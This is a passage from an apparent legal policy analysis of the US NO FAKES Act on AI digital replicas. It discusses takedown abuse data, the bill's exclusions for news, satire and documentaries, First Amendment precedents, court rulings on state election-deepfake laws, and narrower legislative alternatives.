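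Even without a subpoena, the comedian would lose his anonymity if he contested the removal. His counter-notification must include his address, telephone number and email address, and a platform that wants to restore the video has to send the mayor a copy of the counter-notification.

Victims need a way to identify who posted a replica, as the fake Hanks advertisements show. Congress could keep the subpoena but require the platform to notify users and give them a few weeks to object before it discloses their names. A scammer with a false account would be unlikely to come forward, so this would delay the victim but do little to help the scammer.

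### How often takedowns go wrong

Nobody can know how often people would misuse a procedure that doesn't exist yet. The best available evidence comes from copyright, and some of it is old.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed more than three dozen platforms and rights holders. They also examined random samples from more than 100 million notices generated over six months. Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry on the research, *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, lists 1,827 takedown requests in the main sample and another 1,732 in a separate study of Google Image Search.

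The researchers looked at the material behind the requests and classed 28 percent as questionable. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* noted that Google must have honoured most of these, since it was acting on 97.5 percent of all requests. But a questionable request is not necessarily wrong, and no court had ruled on these. A post on a University of Akron blog dismissed the study as overblown and its data as incomplete.

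Karaganis told TorrentFreak that the study found human senders of notices were on average even worse than automated ones. This is relevant here because most private people who complain about a replica would write the notice themselves.

Inserra cites studies in which between 5 and 70 percent of notices were false or improper. That range is too wide to support a forecast, and the studies probably did not all count the same thing.

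YouTube's figures are more recent. They are also more useful for comparison because the company's public webform, like the bill's notice procedure, is open to people without special status, whereas Content ID is open only to a few thousand approved rights holders. The 2025 figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| | July to December 2023 | 2025 |
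|---|---|---|
| Webform requests that YouTube judged likely false claims of ownership | 6.17% | More than 6% |
| Webform removals that uploaders contested | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Content ID claims that uploaders disputed | Less than 1% | 0.51% |
| Content ID disputes that uploaders won | More than 65% | 67% |

The first row counts only requests that YouTube's reviewers caught and rejected, not honest mistakes about fair use. In both periods, attempted abuse was more than ten times as common through the webform as through tools with restricted access. This suggests that the NO FAKES Act could invite abuse, because it would give everyone a right to enforce. YouTube's list of common abusers includes impersonators and "reputation managers", who file copyright complaints to remove allegedly defamatory videos. The bill would give reputation managers a type of complaint better suited to this purpose.

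Many people don't know how to dispute a claim or don't think it is worth the trouble, so the low rate of disputes does not mean that the undisputed claims were correct. A successful dispute does not always mean that the claim was wrong, because in 2023 uploaders also won if the claimant failed to answer within 30 days.

In the second half of 2023, fewer than 1 percent of counter-notifications to YouTube led to a lawsuit. If complainants sued as rarely under the NO FAKES Act, lawsuits would seldom stop a video from being restored. The notary requirement and the platform's freedom to ignore a counter-notification would then keep far more lawful videos offline than lawsuits would.

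AI is also making notices easier to send. The *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, describes large numbers of AI-generated copyright notices in the second half of 2025, some about material that did not exist. The company complained that they used up staff time it needed for genuine notices. Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, many for pages it had never indexed, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Microsoft agreed to remove 99.71 percent of the roughly 255 million links that people asked it to remove from Bing in the first half of 2026. Most of those requests may have been justified, but no company can have lawyers review 255 million links.

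Replica notices might be harder to check than copyright notices. A reviewer can compare a pirated film with the original, but the pothole video has no original. The reviewer would have to work out whether it is fake, whether the mayor agreed to it and whether it counts as parody. Inserra expects more abuse than under the DMCA, which seems plausible, although the $25,000 penalty should deter some people.

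The TAKE IT DOWN Act should eventually provide better evidence because it also covers AI fakes of real people. When its removal rule took effect in May 2026, The Verge (2026) reported that experts warned it might do little for victims and could encourage censorship. These were predictions rather than findings about what platforms had removed. The Act is an imperfect guide because a reviewer can usually recognize an intimate image more easily than a parody.

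### The case for the procedure

Supporters think victims cannot wait for a court. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar described how the actress Jamie Lee Curtis had to appeal publicly to Mark Zuckerberg before Meta removed a fake advertisement that showed her endorsing a dental product. Klobuchar added that most people don't have that kind of influence (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Under the bill, a nurse could send the same notice as Curtis without hiring a lawyer, and the platform would have the same duty to act on it.

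The strongest argument for the procedure is that a platform can remove a fake even if, as in Hanks's case, nobody finds its maker. A lawsuit over an advertisement that runs for two weeks will usually come too late. The sponsors believe they have dealt with the main objection. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, presents the counter-notification as better protection for free speech.

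Some platforms want the bill too. TikTok praised it as "a clear, federal standard", according to CQ-Roll Call (2026), and YouTube has supported it since an earlier version. A fixed procedure spares platforms from deciding who is right in a dispute. YouTube says it is "not in a position" to determine who owns a work in copyright disputes because it is not a court, and it is no better placed to know whether an actor signed a licence.

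YouTube can also afford the procedure more easily than most platforms because it already runs Content ID and has a team that reviews removal requests. A small competitor would have to build or buy a matching system. Other technology companies are less enthusiastic about the bill. The trade group NetChoice called the counter-notification system "unworkable" and warned that the bill would give platforms a financial reason to remove too much.

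The supporters' case doesn't depend on the provisions that critics dislike most. Curtis could have had the advertisement removed just as quickly if the bill let uploaders sign electronically and required platforms to restore material when the complainant doesn't sue. The advertiser behind an obvious scam would rarely send a counter-notification under his real name anyway.

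## Which replicas would need no consent

A comedian who contests the removal of his replica of a mayor has to explain why he did not need the mayor's permission. The reported text of the NO FAKES Act has five exclusions he could cite, based on how someone uses a replica. It also has separate exemptions for nonprofit libraries, archives and schools.

### The five exclusions

Under the text that the U.S. Senate printed in June, these uses would need no consent:

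| Use | Conditions |
|---|---|
| News, public affairs or sports report | The report is "bona fide", and the replica is its subject or materially relevant to its subject |
| Documentary, historical or biographical portrayal of people as themselves, with "some degree of fictionalization" | The use does not create a false impression that the work is an authentic one in which the person took part. A special rule applies to songs in films |
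| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody | The use is "consistent with the public interest in" bona fide work of that kind |
| Fleeting or negligible use | None |
| Advertisement for any of the above | The replica is relevant to the subject of the advertised work |

The news exclusion clearly covers a television report that shows the fake Hanks advertisement to discuss it. FIRE, a free speech group, warned in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, its critique of the 2025 bill, that lawyers would have to review every story about political deepfakes. That seems exaggerated, because a fake is obviously the subject of a story about it.

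Re-enactments are harder to classify. A news site might obtain the transcript of a senator's private call and publish an unlabelled video in which a replica of the senator speaks the words. The replica is probably relevant, since the senator's words are the story, but a court would have to decide whether the video is bona fide news. The exclusion contains no rule against misleading viewers. In 2024, the Motion Picture Association proposed one for news, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

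The relevance condition would help David Attenborough. A bulletin about American politics has nothing to do with him, so a publisher who cloned his voice to read it could not rely on the news exclusion. The publisher might still call the bulletin political commentary, because the bill does not require the commentary to be about the person in the replica. A court would have to decide whether using a trusted voice to deliver someone else's opinions counts as bona fide commentary. Congress could limit the exclusion to commentary about the person depicted, but then it would no longer cover satire that uses a famous face to mock something else.

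The bill does not define "fleeting or negligible". A replica of Hanks that is visible for a second in a crowd should qualify. A three-second appearance at the climax of a film would also qualify on a literal reading, since a use only has to be fleeting *or* negligible.

The advertising exclusion would let a studio show a replica in the trailer for a biographical film. It would not help the dentist, because a dental plan is not a film, news report or other listed work.

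None of the five exclusions applies if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct, as federal criminal law defines it, so the victim of a pornographic deepfake would not have to argue about whether it was satire. The rule also covers serious work. A news programme would need consent to show the explicit part of a deepfake it was reporting on, as would a biographical film that put a replica in a simulated sex scene.

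### Libraries, archives and schools

The exemptions for libraries, archives and schools are new in this year's bill, as Manatt noted. To qualify, a nonprofit library or archive must have a public service mission and trained staff or volunteers, and its collections must be open to the public or at least to outside researchers. It must also have acquired or licensed its materials lawfully and make them available in line with copyright law. If a court held that an archive of web pages had infringed copyright by copying some of them, a plaintiff could argue that the archive had lost the exemption altogether.

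Accredited nonprofit schools, colleges and universities would be exempt for activities that have no purpose of direct or indirect commercial advantage. Their employees would be exempt while doing their jobs, and so would companies that provide the institutions with online or network access. For-profit colleges and homeschooling parents would have to rely on the five exclusions. So would students, because they are not employees.

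The special rule on sexually explicit replicas does not affect these exemptions, so a qualifying archive could keep explicit deepfakes for researchers to study.

### A teacher's video of Ronald Reagan

FIRE imagined a fourth-grade teacher who uses AI to make a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, then faces thousands of dollars in damages because it looks too real. The 2025 bill had no school exemption. Under the reported text, she would be exempt if her school is an accredited nonprofit and she made the video as part of her job, with no commercial purpose.

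There may also be nobody with a right to sue. Reagan died in 2004, so his right holder would have to register during the 90-day window. This should not be difficult, because his old films could serve as proof of public use. If nobody registered, anyone could publish the video. If someone registered and kept renewing, the right could last until 2074.

The teacher would have less protection if she posted the video on her own YouTube channel and earned money from it. A court might find that she was no longer acting as an employee and had a commercial purpose. She would then have to rely on the historical exclusion, like anyone else who makes history videos.

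The statement required in a removal notice covers the five exclusions but not the school exemption, so Reagan's right holder could get a school's video removed from a public site without asking whether the school was exempt.

### Re-creations in documentaries and biographical films

FIRE's broader complaint was that the condition about false impressions "swallows the exception" and endangers any realistic re-creation. That goes too far, because every digital replica is highly realistic by definition. If realism alone created a false impression, the documentary and historical exclusion would never apply. A judge would have to decide whether viewers would mistake the work for a real recording, however real the person in it looks.

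A label should help to answer that question because it can affect what viewers believe, though it is not a defence in itself. The bill bars disclaimers as evidence that a resemblance is coincidental, but the documentary exclusion has no such bar, so a judge could reasonably infer that they count there. Congress should make this explicit, because a filmmaker who reads that disclaimers are no defence might not add one.

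A documentary about a dead union leader might combine real interviews with her and a re-creation of a speech that nobody filmed. The bill permits such a scene in principle, and a clear caption should protect the director. Without a caption, viewers would probably assume the speech was real too. The director could reply that the condition refers to the *work*, and that the leader did take part in the film. A court would have to decide whether "work" means the whole film or only the re-created scene. The second reading is more sensible, because otherwise one real interview could excuse any number of fake scenes.

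FIRE also mentioned filmmakers who patch gaps in archival footage. They may face more risk because viewers don't notice a good patch, although a repair of a few frames might count as negligible.

California is more forgiving of honest mistakes. Bigman explains in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* that the state's law on dead performers withholds protection from a documentary only if its makers intended to create a false impression and succeeded. The Motion Picture Association had asked for the same two conditions. Under the NO FAKES Act, only the false impression would matter, so a director who sincerely thought the caption was clear enough could still lose. This makes cases easier for plaintiffs to prove, but it will encourage cautious directors to ask for permission they may not need.

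The effect can also change as a film circulates. The Judiciary Committee removed the word "production" from the condition, which now refers only to the *use* of a replica. If a fan posts the re-created speech without its caption, the fan may break the law even though the director did not.

Suppose a studio makes a biographical film about Marilyn Monroe with a replica in the leading role, and her right holder has registered in time. Few viewers would think that a woman who died in 1962 had taken part, so the studio probably wouldn't need anyone's consent. The script could invent some conversations, but a court would have to decide whether a wholly invented murder plot was still only "some degree" of fictionalization.

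If a replica of Monroe's voice sings on the soundtrack, the biographical exclusion covers that recording only to the extent that the First Amendment protects its use. The studio could therefore replicate her face without a licence but might need one for her singing. It could avoid this problem by licensing her old recordings or hiring an impersonator, since neither would be a digital replica. If it used the replicated voice, its lawyers would have to predict whether a court would find the use constitutionally protected, although exclusions are listed to make such predictions unnecessary.

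A film about Tom Hanks would be riskier because he is alive, and viewers might well believe he had agreed to play himself. But if the studio made clear that he had not taken part, the bill would seem to allow it to cast his replica against his wishes, so he would not have the control that Lourd promises.

### The Klobuchar fake

On 30 July 2025, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn led a hearing on data privacy. Someone used the footage to make a fake video in which Klobuchar appears to vulgarly attack a jeans advertisement featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney and complain that Democrats were "too fat to wear jeans or too ugly to go outside". The clip drew more than a million views on X. Klobuchar (2025) recounts in *What I didn't say about Sydney Sweeney* that TikTok removed the video and Meta labelled it as AI. X refused to do either and suggested she try to get a Community Note,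 a correction written by users. She hoped that most people would recognize the fake, but some clearly believed it.

Under the bill's text, the video is a digital replica because it materially alters a real appearance. The rule on sexually explicit replicas does not apply, since coarse remarks are not sexual conduct. It does not directly matter that the video fooled people, because the condition about false impressions applies only to documentary, historical and biographical works.

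A court would have to decide whether the video was bona fide satire. Its maker could argue that it mocked a politician and her party with remarks too absurd to take seriously. Klobuchar could reply that it looked and sounded real, and that an honest satirist would have labelled it. The maker seems to have the better argument, but neither side could be confident of winning.

The phrase "consistent with the public interest in" makes the outcome harder to predict. It could mean that each video must itself serve the public interest, in which case a judge would have to decide whether a vulgar joke about jeans did so. The more natural reading is that the use must be consistent with the public's interest in satire in general. Inserra expects people to exploit the stricter reading by claiming that criticism of them serves no public interest. He points to Senator Peter Welch, who argued at the committee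 meeting that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint because the advertisement "was not satire". Even if Welch was right, the advertisement might still have been criticism, which is also on the list.

The words "bona fide" are still useful, because without some requirement of good faith, someone who faked a damaging recording could call it satire. Klobuchar describes how someone cloned the voice of a Maryland high school principal and faked a recording of him making racist and antisemitic remarks. He was already on administrative leave by the time anyone proved it was fake.

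Senator Ted Cruz gave a different example of political speech that needs protection. He praised the "hysterical" AI videos from Spencer Pratt's failed campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, some of which showed Pratt, a former reality television star, as Batman and Luke Skywalker, according to the law firm CMS. But Pratt can authorize replicas of himself, so the bill would affect his videos only if they also contained realistic copies of other people.

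### A harmless cameo

A student would need a licence to include a realistic replica of Tom Hanks in a comedy, chatting with the hero on a bus for two minutes, unless she could persuade a court that the scene was satire or that the First Amendment protected it. No exclusion clearly applies, because the film is not about Hanks's life, makes no comment on him, and shows the replica for too long to count as fleeting. A notice at the start explaining that he had nothing to do with the film would be no defence.

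The Motion Picture Association's proposal would have permitted the scene because it exempted any representation of people as themselves, "regardless of the degree of fictionalization". Bigman points out that New York has a similar exclusion for dead performers, except in live musical performances.

One argument for requiring consent even here is that actors normally get paid for cameos, and a producer with a large budget could use free replicas to avoid hiring them. That argument is weak when applied to a student who could never have afforded Hanks, but the bill would treat the student and the producer the same way.

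### A closed list or an open test

Inserra objects that the exclusions are a closed list, which leaves out lawful speech that fits none of the categories. Manfredi (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* that a White House framework asked for exceptions for parody, satire, news "and other expressive works". That wording would cover the student's film and might also cover "Heart on My Sleeve", since a song is an expressive work too. The Copyright Office had warned that an unlimited exception of this kind could make the law "toothless" against voice clones in music.

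Supporters of the list value its predictability. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* argues that naming the protected uses ensures "there is no uncertainty". The Motion Picture Association told the Copyright Office that filmmakers need to know what the law allows before they start expensive projects. The list would provide some of that certainty, especially for news reports about fakes and for films about people who died long ago. Some uncertainty would remain because the law depends on terms such as "bona fide" and "some degree".

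The main alternative is a balancing test, like copyright's fair use, in which a court weighs several factors. The Copyright Office preferred this approach, partly because categories such as "news" are hard to define online. The law firm Schwabe lists the factors the Office suggested: whether the use is commercial, whether it is expressive or political, how relevant the replica is, whether the use is intentionally deceptive, whether the replica is labelled, how much harm it causes and whether the user acted in good faith. Most of these would favour the student. They would not settle the Klobuchar case, because the video's political subject favours its maker but the lack of a label favours the senator.

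An open test might not protect more speech than a list. The RIAA, the record labels' trade group, also wanted courts to weigh each case, because it thought fixed exclusions risked protecting speech too much. Authors Alliance's *Some Initial Thoughts on the US Copyright Office Report on AI* (2024) argued instead that most laws should lean towards overprotecting speech, but found that the Copyright Office had said too little about how to do so.

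The wording of the factors can decide a case. Under the NO AI FRAUD Act, an earlier House bill, a court would have asked whether the use was commercial, whether it competed with the right holder's work, and whether the person was "necessary for and relevant to" the main expressive purpose. The student would probably have failed the last test, since another passenger could have sat on the bus. Bigman thinks this factor would turn judges into art critics. He also notes that the bill left out the fair use factor on how much the defendant took, which would have helped people who made only trivial use of a likeness.

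Montana's 2025 law lists news, criticism, satire and similar uses as lawful, but only "to the extent" that the federal and state constitutions protect them. A satirist there has to win a constitutional argument that would have been available without the list. How a judge would rule is also hard to predict. According to the Copyright Office, courts around the country use at least five different tests in publicity cases and have reached conflicting results on similar facts.

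Denmark's culture minister introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 with a more flexible list of exceptions. According to Locke Step's *A Property in His Face*, the list includes caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, and ends with "etc." Congress could be more precise by keeping the five exclusions and adding one for other expressive uses that neither mislead viewers nor replace a performance the maker would otherwise have paid for. That would protect the student but not the producer who wants free cameos.

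Cruz raised a separate objection in the Senate on 30 September, saying that the exception for parody and satire "leaves it to Big Tech to make the decision". An open test would make this problem worse, because platforms would have to apply it before any judge did, and a moderator can check a video against a list more easily than she can weigh seven factors.

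## Whether the bill is compatible with the First Amendment

If the First Amendment protects the student's film with the Hanks replica on the bus, she should win even though no exclusion covers it, because Congress can't take away a constitutional protection by leaving a use off a list. Opponents think the First Amendment protects most replicas the NO FAKES Act would cover. Supporters compare the digital replication right to copyright, which judges routinely enforce against speakers.

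### The opponents' argument

Opponents start from the premise that films and videos, including computer-generated scenes, are speech. The Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to films in *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) and rejected the argument that studios lose it by making films for profit. Sheffner (2024) cited that case to the Senate on behalf of the Motion Picture Association in *Responses by Ben Sheffner*, and contrasted films with *commercial speech*, such as advertising, which gets less protection.

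Congress can ban misleading advertisements outright, so a claim over the Hanks dental advertisement would raise few constitutional problems. FIRE wrote that "almost all" of the replicas the bill covers are fully protected speech. Nobody has counted them, and the protected share must depend on how many are advertisements or scams.

The next premise is that the bill restricts speech because of its content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is *content-based* if it applies to speech because of the topic discussed or the message expressed. Under the NO FAKES Act, a judge would have to consider who appears in a video and whether the video is news, satire or something else.

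Supporters can answer that in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court later upheld a distinction between types of billboard even though officials had to read a billboard to apply it. That ruling helps them defend a rule that depends on who appears in a video. It helps less with the exclusions, which the sponsors included to protect speech but which make the bill look more content-based because they favour some kinds of speech over others.

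A content-based law normally has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which few laws do. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so that no less restrictive rule would work as well. If a court thought the bill was content-neutral, it would apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires that the law serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

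Preventing fraud would satisfy the first half of either test. Sheffner also accepted that Congress has a legitimate interest in stopping replicas that replace living performers' work, because they threaten those performers' livelihoods. But he argued that this interest ends when the performer dies. American law has never let heirs sue over a libel of the dead, and he thought restricting replicas of dead performers would probably fail strict scrutiny. His association now backs the bill, but heirs could still hold the right for up to 70 years. The objection about dead performers looks stronger than the general one, because a dead actor can't lose work or feel insulted.

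Finally, opponents point out that the bill reaches replicas that deceive and harm nobody. Sheffner's examples were the film *Forrest Gump* and the television series *For All Mankind*, whose makers used replicas of real people without needing their consent. *Forrest Gump* altered newsreel footage so that its fictional hero, played by Tom Hanks, seemed to meet President Kennedy, and no sensible viewer thought the meeting had really happened. The bill's historical exclusion might cover such a scene, but a studio could not be sure, and Sheffner feared that filmmakers would avoid such scenes. Lawyers call it a *chilling effect* when people give up lawful speech because they can't tell whether a court will punish it.

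The argument is strong if the only harms that count are deception and lost income, because a narrower law could prevent both without restricting Kennedy's handshake. The bill's supporters therefore need to show either that strict scrutiny does not apply or that using someone's likeness without consent is itself a harm.

### The supporters' argument

Jeffrey Bennett, the general counsel of SAG-AFTRA, argued in Daily Journal that courts have upheld copyright and trademark law even though both restrict expression. He wrote that courts do so when the law has suitable limits and is viewpoint-neutral, meaning that it does not favour one side of a debate. The NO FAKES Act would apply equally to a replica that praises a senator and one that attacks her. Her critics could still write an article, draw a cartoon, hire an impressionist or show real footage.

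Viewpoint neutrality helps the bill, but under *Reed* a law can be neutral between viewpoints and still be content-based. The bill might also be less neutral in practice, because a senator would authorize flattering replicas and refuse hostile ones.

Copyright owners also refuse licences to their critics, which is one reason fair use matters. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court explained that copyright has two built-in protections for speech. It covers an author's expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and it permits fair use. The Court saw no need for further First Amendment review as long as Congress kept to copyright's traditional limits.

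The NO FAKES Act has a rough equivalent of copyright's distinction between ideas and expression, since anyone could still use a person's name, opinions and life story. Instead of fair use, it has only a closed list of exceptions. A court would also be reluctant to say that Congress had kept to the traditional limits of a right it had just created. Copyright shows that a property right can be compatible with free speech, but the comparison does not exempt this one from First Amendment review.

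Bennett's main precedent is *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court's leading decision on the right of publicity. Hugo Zacchini performed a human cannonball act of about 15 seconds at an Ohio fair. A television reporter filmed the whole act after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the evening news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not prevent Ohio from making the station pay. It compared Ohio's interest to the purpose of copyright, because a performer who cannot charge for an act has less reason to create one.

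The Zacchini decision is not enough to settle the question in supporters' favor. The Court relied heavily on the fact that the station broadcast Zacchini's entire act, while a digital replica usually shows something the person never performed. Supporters can fairly reply that a good voice clone takes more from a singer than a broadcast of one performance does, since it could replace the singer in every future recording. That argument applies to "Heart on My Sleeve", but not to a video mocking a teacher, which doesn't replace anything she sells.

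Zacchini also asked only for money, not for an order stopping the broadcast, whereas the NO FAKES Act would let people have replicas removed. The Court distinguished his economic interest from the protection of feelings and reputation. The precedent is therefore most useful to professional performers and least useful to the private individuals whom the sponsors often mention.

Later courts have reached different conclusions. In 2013 two federal appeals courts let former college quarterbacks sue Electronic Arts over football games that contained realistic digital versions of them. The judges asked whether the games had added enough creative expression to *transform* the players' likenesses. They decided the games had not, because the digital players did what the real ones were known for. A singer whose digital clone sings would have a good argument under this test.

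But in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against an army sergeant who said that the hero of *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The court treated his publicity claim as a content-based restriction on speech and found no compelling interest to justify it. It distinguished *Zacchini* because the sergeant had not built a performance or a marketable identity for the filmmakers to take. A teacher or nurse depicted in a digital replica would be in much the same position. She could argue that the replica copies her actual face, whereas an actor played the sergeant, but a court would have to accept that this difference matters.

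Bennett describes the bill as a rule against using replicas "for commercial exploitation or performance replacement". His argument best fits a rule that narrow, which would be easier to defend under the First Amendment, but the text the committee reported is broader. It requires neither a commercial purpose nor a lost performance.

### Deception or consent

If the bill's purpose were only to prevent deception, its rule on disclaimers would be hard to justify, because a prominent label can do that with much less restriction on speech. A general interest in truth would not be enough to justify the rule either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as unprotected just because they are false.

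The rule makes more sense if its purpose is to protect consent, which Rothman treats separately from deception of the public. New York has moved towards a consent rule. Its law on dead performers used to cover only replicas likely to deceive the public, but legislators removed that condition in December 2025.

The best precedents for a consent rule come from cases about intimate pictures. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing such pictures without permission. The pictures were real, so nobody was deceived, but the court found that the law passed strict scrutiny because of the harm to victims' privacy. Rothman cites a 2021 case in which Texas's highest criminal court read a similar law as covering only people who knew there was no consent or were reckless about it. The NO FAKES Act already has a knowledge requirement for individuals.

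Intimate pictures are easier to restrict because they rarely contribute to public debate. A politician has a weaker interest in stopping an insulting replica. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a parody advertisement that portrayed him describing sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for its truth. Dignity alone would therefore not justify a politician's claim.

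A claim based on lack of consent seems most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when the person depicted is private and the replica has nothing to do with public affairs. The bill would give a senator and a nurse the same right and rely on its exclusions to treat their cases differently.

### What judges have done with deepfake laws

States have already tested some of these questions by regulating election deepfakes. AB 2655, one of two such laws California passed in 2024, required large platforms to act against deceptive election material. Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 preempted the entire law, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). That ruling has little bearing on the NO FAKES Act, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute and this bill would do so.

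The other law, AB 2839, is more relevant. It covered deceptive, AI-generated election material in the 120 days before a vote and let recipients sue for damages. Satirists could post their work if they labelled it. Christopher Kohls, who had cloned Kamala Harris's voice for a parody campaign advertisement, and The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law.

California argued that it was restricting only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm. Mendez accepted that honest elections were a compelling interest, but found that AB 2839 was not the least restrictive way to protect them and that it both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).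 It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that made the same candidate look good. Mendez agreed that deepfakes could endanger elections, but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted (Calvert, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, 2026). The law applied from February of each election year until the general election. It exempted broadcasters and some service providers, and protected anyone who added a disclaimer in the required format. The Babylon Bee sued again, and on 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. She called it "presumptively invalid" because it discriminated by content and speaker and restricted political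 speech (Bloomberg Law, *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*, 2026).

Neither decision binds other courts, and the NO FAKES Act differs from both laws. It covers praise as well as attacks, is not limited to elections, and gives the right to sue to the person depicted rather than to anyone who sees the video. It also would not require satirists to add labels that would spoil their jokes. However, someone who labels a replica that is not satire would have less protection than under the state laws. The bill's exemptions for nonprofit schools and libraries also favour some speakers over others, which was one of Park's objections to Hawaii's law.

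Rulings on state replica statutes would be better guides, but little such case law exists. New York, Louisiana and Tennessee were the first states to regulate replicas in expressive works, and in May 2024 Sheffner knew of no claim under any of those provisions. The Lovo ruling applied an older New York statute to a company selling voices, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat a film or a political video under the newer laws.

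### Why a court might strike down only part of it

Mendez and Park could reject whole laws because they targeted political speech. A similar *facial challenge*, which asks a court to strike down an entire law, would be harder to win against the NO FAKES Act. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The bill's constitutional applications would include those against fake endorsements, investment scams and pornographic fakes of private people. A judge could not easily conclude that its applications to satirical videos and student films outweigh these.

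The student would have a better chance with an *as-applied challenge*, in which the court decides only whether Congress may punish her for her own film. If she won, Hanks could still sue the dental advertiser. A court might also strike down the right that continues after death and leave the rights of living people in place, if it thought Congress would have wanted to keep them.

Courts can sometimes fix a content-based law by removing its exemptions. In 2020 the Supreme Court kept a ban on robocalls but struck down its exemption for calls to collect government debts, so the law restricted more speech than before. People worried about free speech would not want a judge to fix the NO FAKES Act by deleting its exclusion for satire. Judges would be more likely to interpret the exclusions broadly or add constitutional exceptions case by case.

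This would be slow for the people who need protection. Each speaker would have to raise the Constitution as a defence, usually at their own expense, and a student who faces at least $5,000 in damages may prefer to delete her film. Platforms would also have an incentive to remove it, because they risk heavy damages if they misjudge satire, and her constitutional right would be of limited use if no platform were willing to show the film.

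### The senators' reservations

Several members of the Judiciary Committee raised free speech concerns when they advanced the bill in June. Mike Lee of Utah said the text raised "some potentially significant concerns". He wanted to protect creators without accidentally chilling speech or weakening established First Amendment principles, Roll Call reported. Ted Cruz of Texas and Eric Schmitt of Missouri also noted concerns. Weld (2026) reported in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* that the senators thought they could resolve the problems before a full Senate vote. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the senators had agreed to work with the bill's sponsors.

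Cruz still objected to the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. He also asked whether it might cover the AI images that President Trump often shares, or satire from The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Some of this worry is misplaced. The Onion's written articles contain no digital replicas, and Trump can authorize any replica of himself. A realistic video of one of Trump's opponents is a better example, because a court would have to decide whether it was satire or criticism.

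Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and was a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. This is a good defence of one part of the bill, since the First Amendment does not protect fraud, but the bill also covers replicas that involve no fraud. Coons had said in May that the revised version strengthened protections "without compromising Americans' free speech rights", according to Senator Blackburn's office. The counter-notification process gives this claim some support, but it deals with wrongful removals and does not change which replicas are illegal.

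Peter Welch of Vermont, a cosponsor, argued for the law by describing a fake of Representative Becca Balint to the committee. He said it was entirely realistic, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Calls for Support to Advance Bipartisan “NO FAKES Act* (2026). It used her image and voice to express positions she completely opposes, and nothing indicated that AI had produced it.

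Inserra treats Welch's remark that the fake was not satire as a sign that politicians want to suppress criticism. That seems unfair, because Welch's complaint was that viewers could not tell the video was fake. His objection would not apply if Balint's opponents had used an actor in a wig or written an attack in their own words. But Welch also said the bill was needed to protect "truth", and *Alvarez* shows why Congress cannot rely on that reason alone. His example supports a rule against deceptive replicas of politicians but gives no reason to ban clearly labelled ones.

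A court might consider such remarks if someone argued that Congress meant to silence critics. One senator's speech would be weak evidence of what the whole Congress intended, especially since the bill applies to everyone's likeness and exempts criticism.

### Narrower alternatives

In a June 2026 letter, EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups urged Congress to examine existing remedies and pursue narrowly tailored solutions. FIRE and Inserra also emphasize existing law, including fraud and defamation law. Other possible rules come from state laws, a bill on sexual deepfakes and the film studios' concession about performers.

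| Narrower rule | Examples it would cover | Examples it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | The fake Hanks advertisement, defamatory fakes | In many states, the clone of David Attenborough's voice |
| Add remedies for sexual fakes | Pornographic deepfakes | False endorsements, cloned voices, fake political speeches |
| Prohibit only deceptive replicas | The fake Hanks advertisement, the Balint fake | Songs openly sold as AI imitations of a singer |
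| Prohibit only replicas that replace a living performer's work | Songs in a cloned voice, unpaid digital cameos | Fakes of teachers and politicians |

Relying on existing law would restrict no additional speech, but it would leave gaps in protection between states. Defamation law could help Balint if the positions falsely attributed to her damaged her reputation, and whoever made the fake would have trouble claiming they didn't know she never said those words. It would help less when a replica says something false that doesn't harm the person's reputation.

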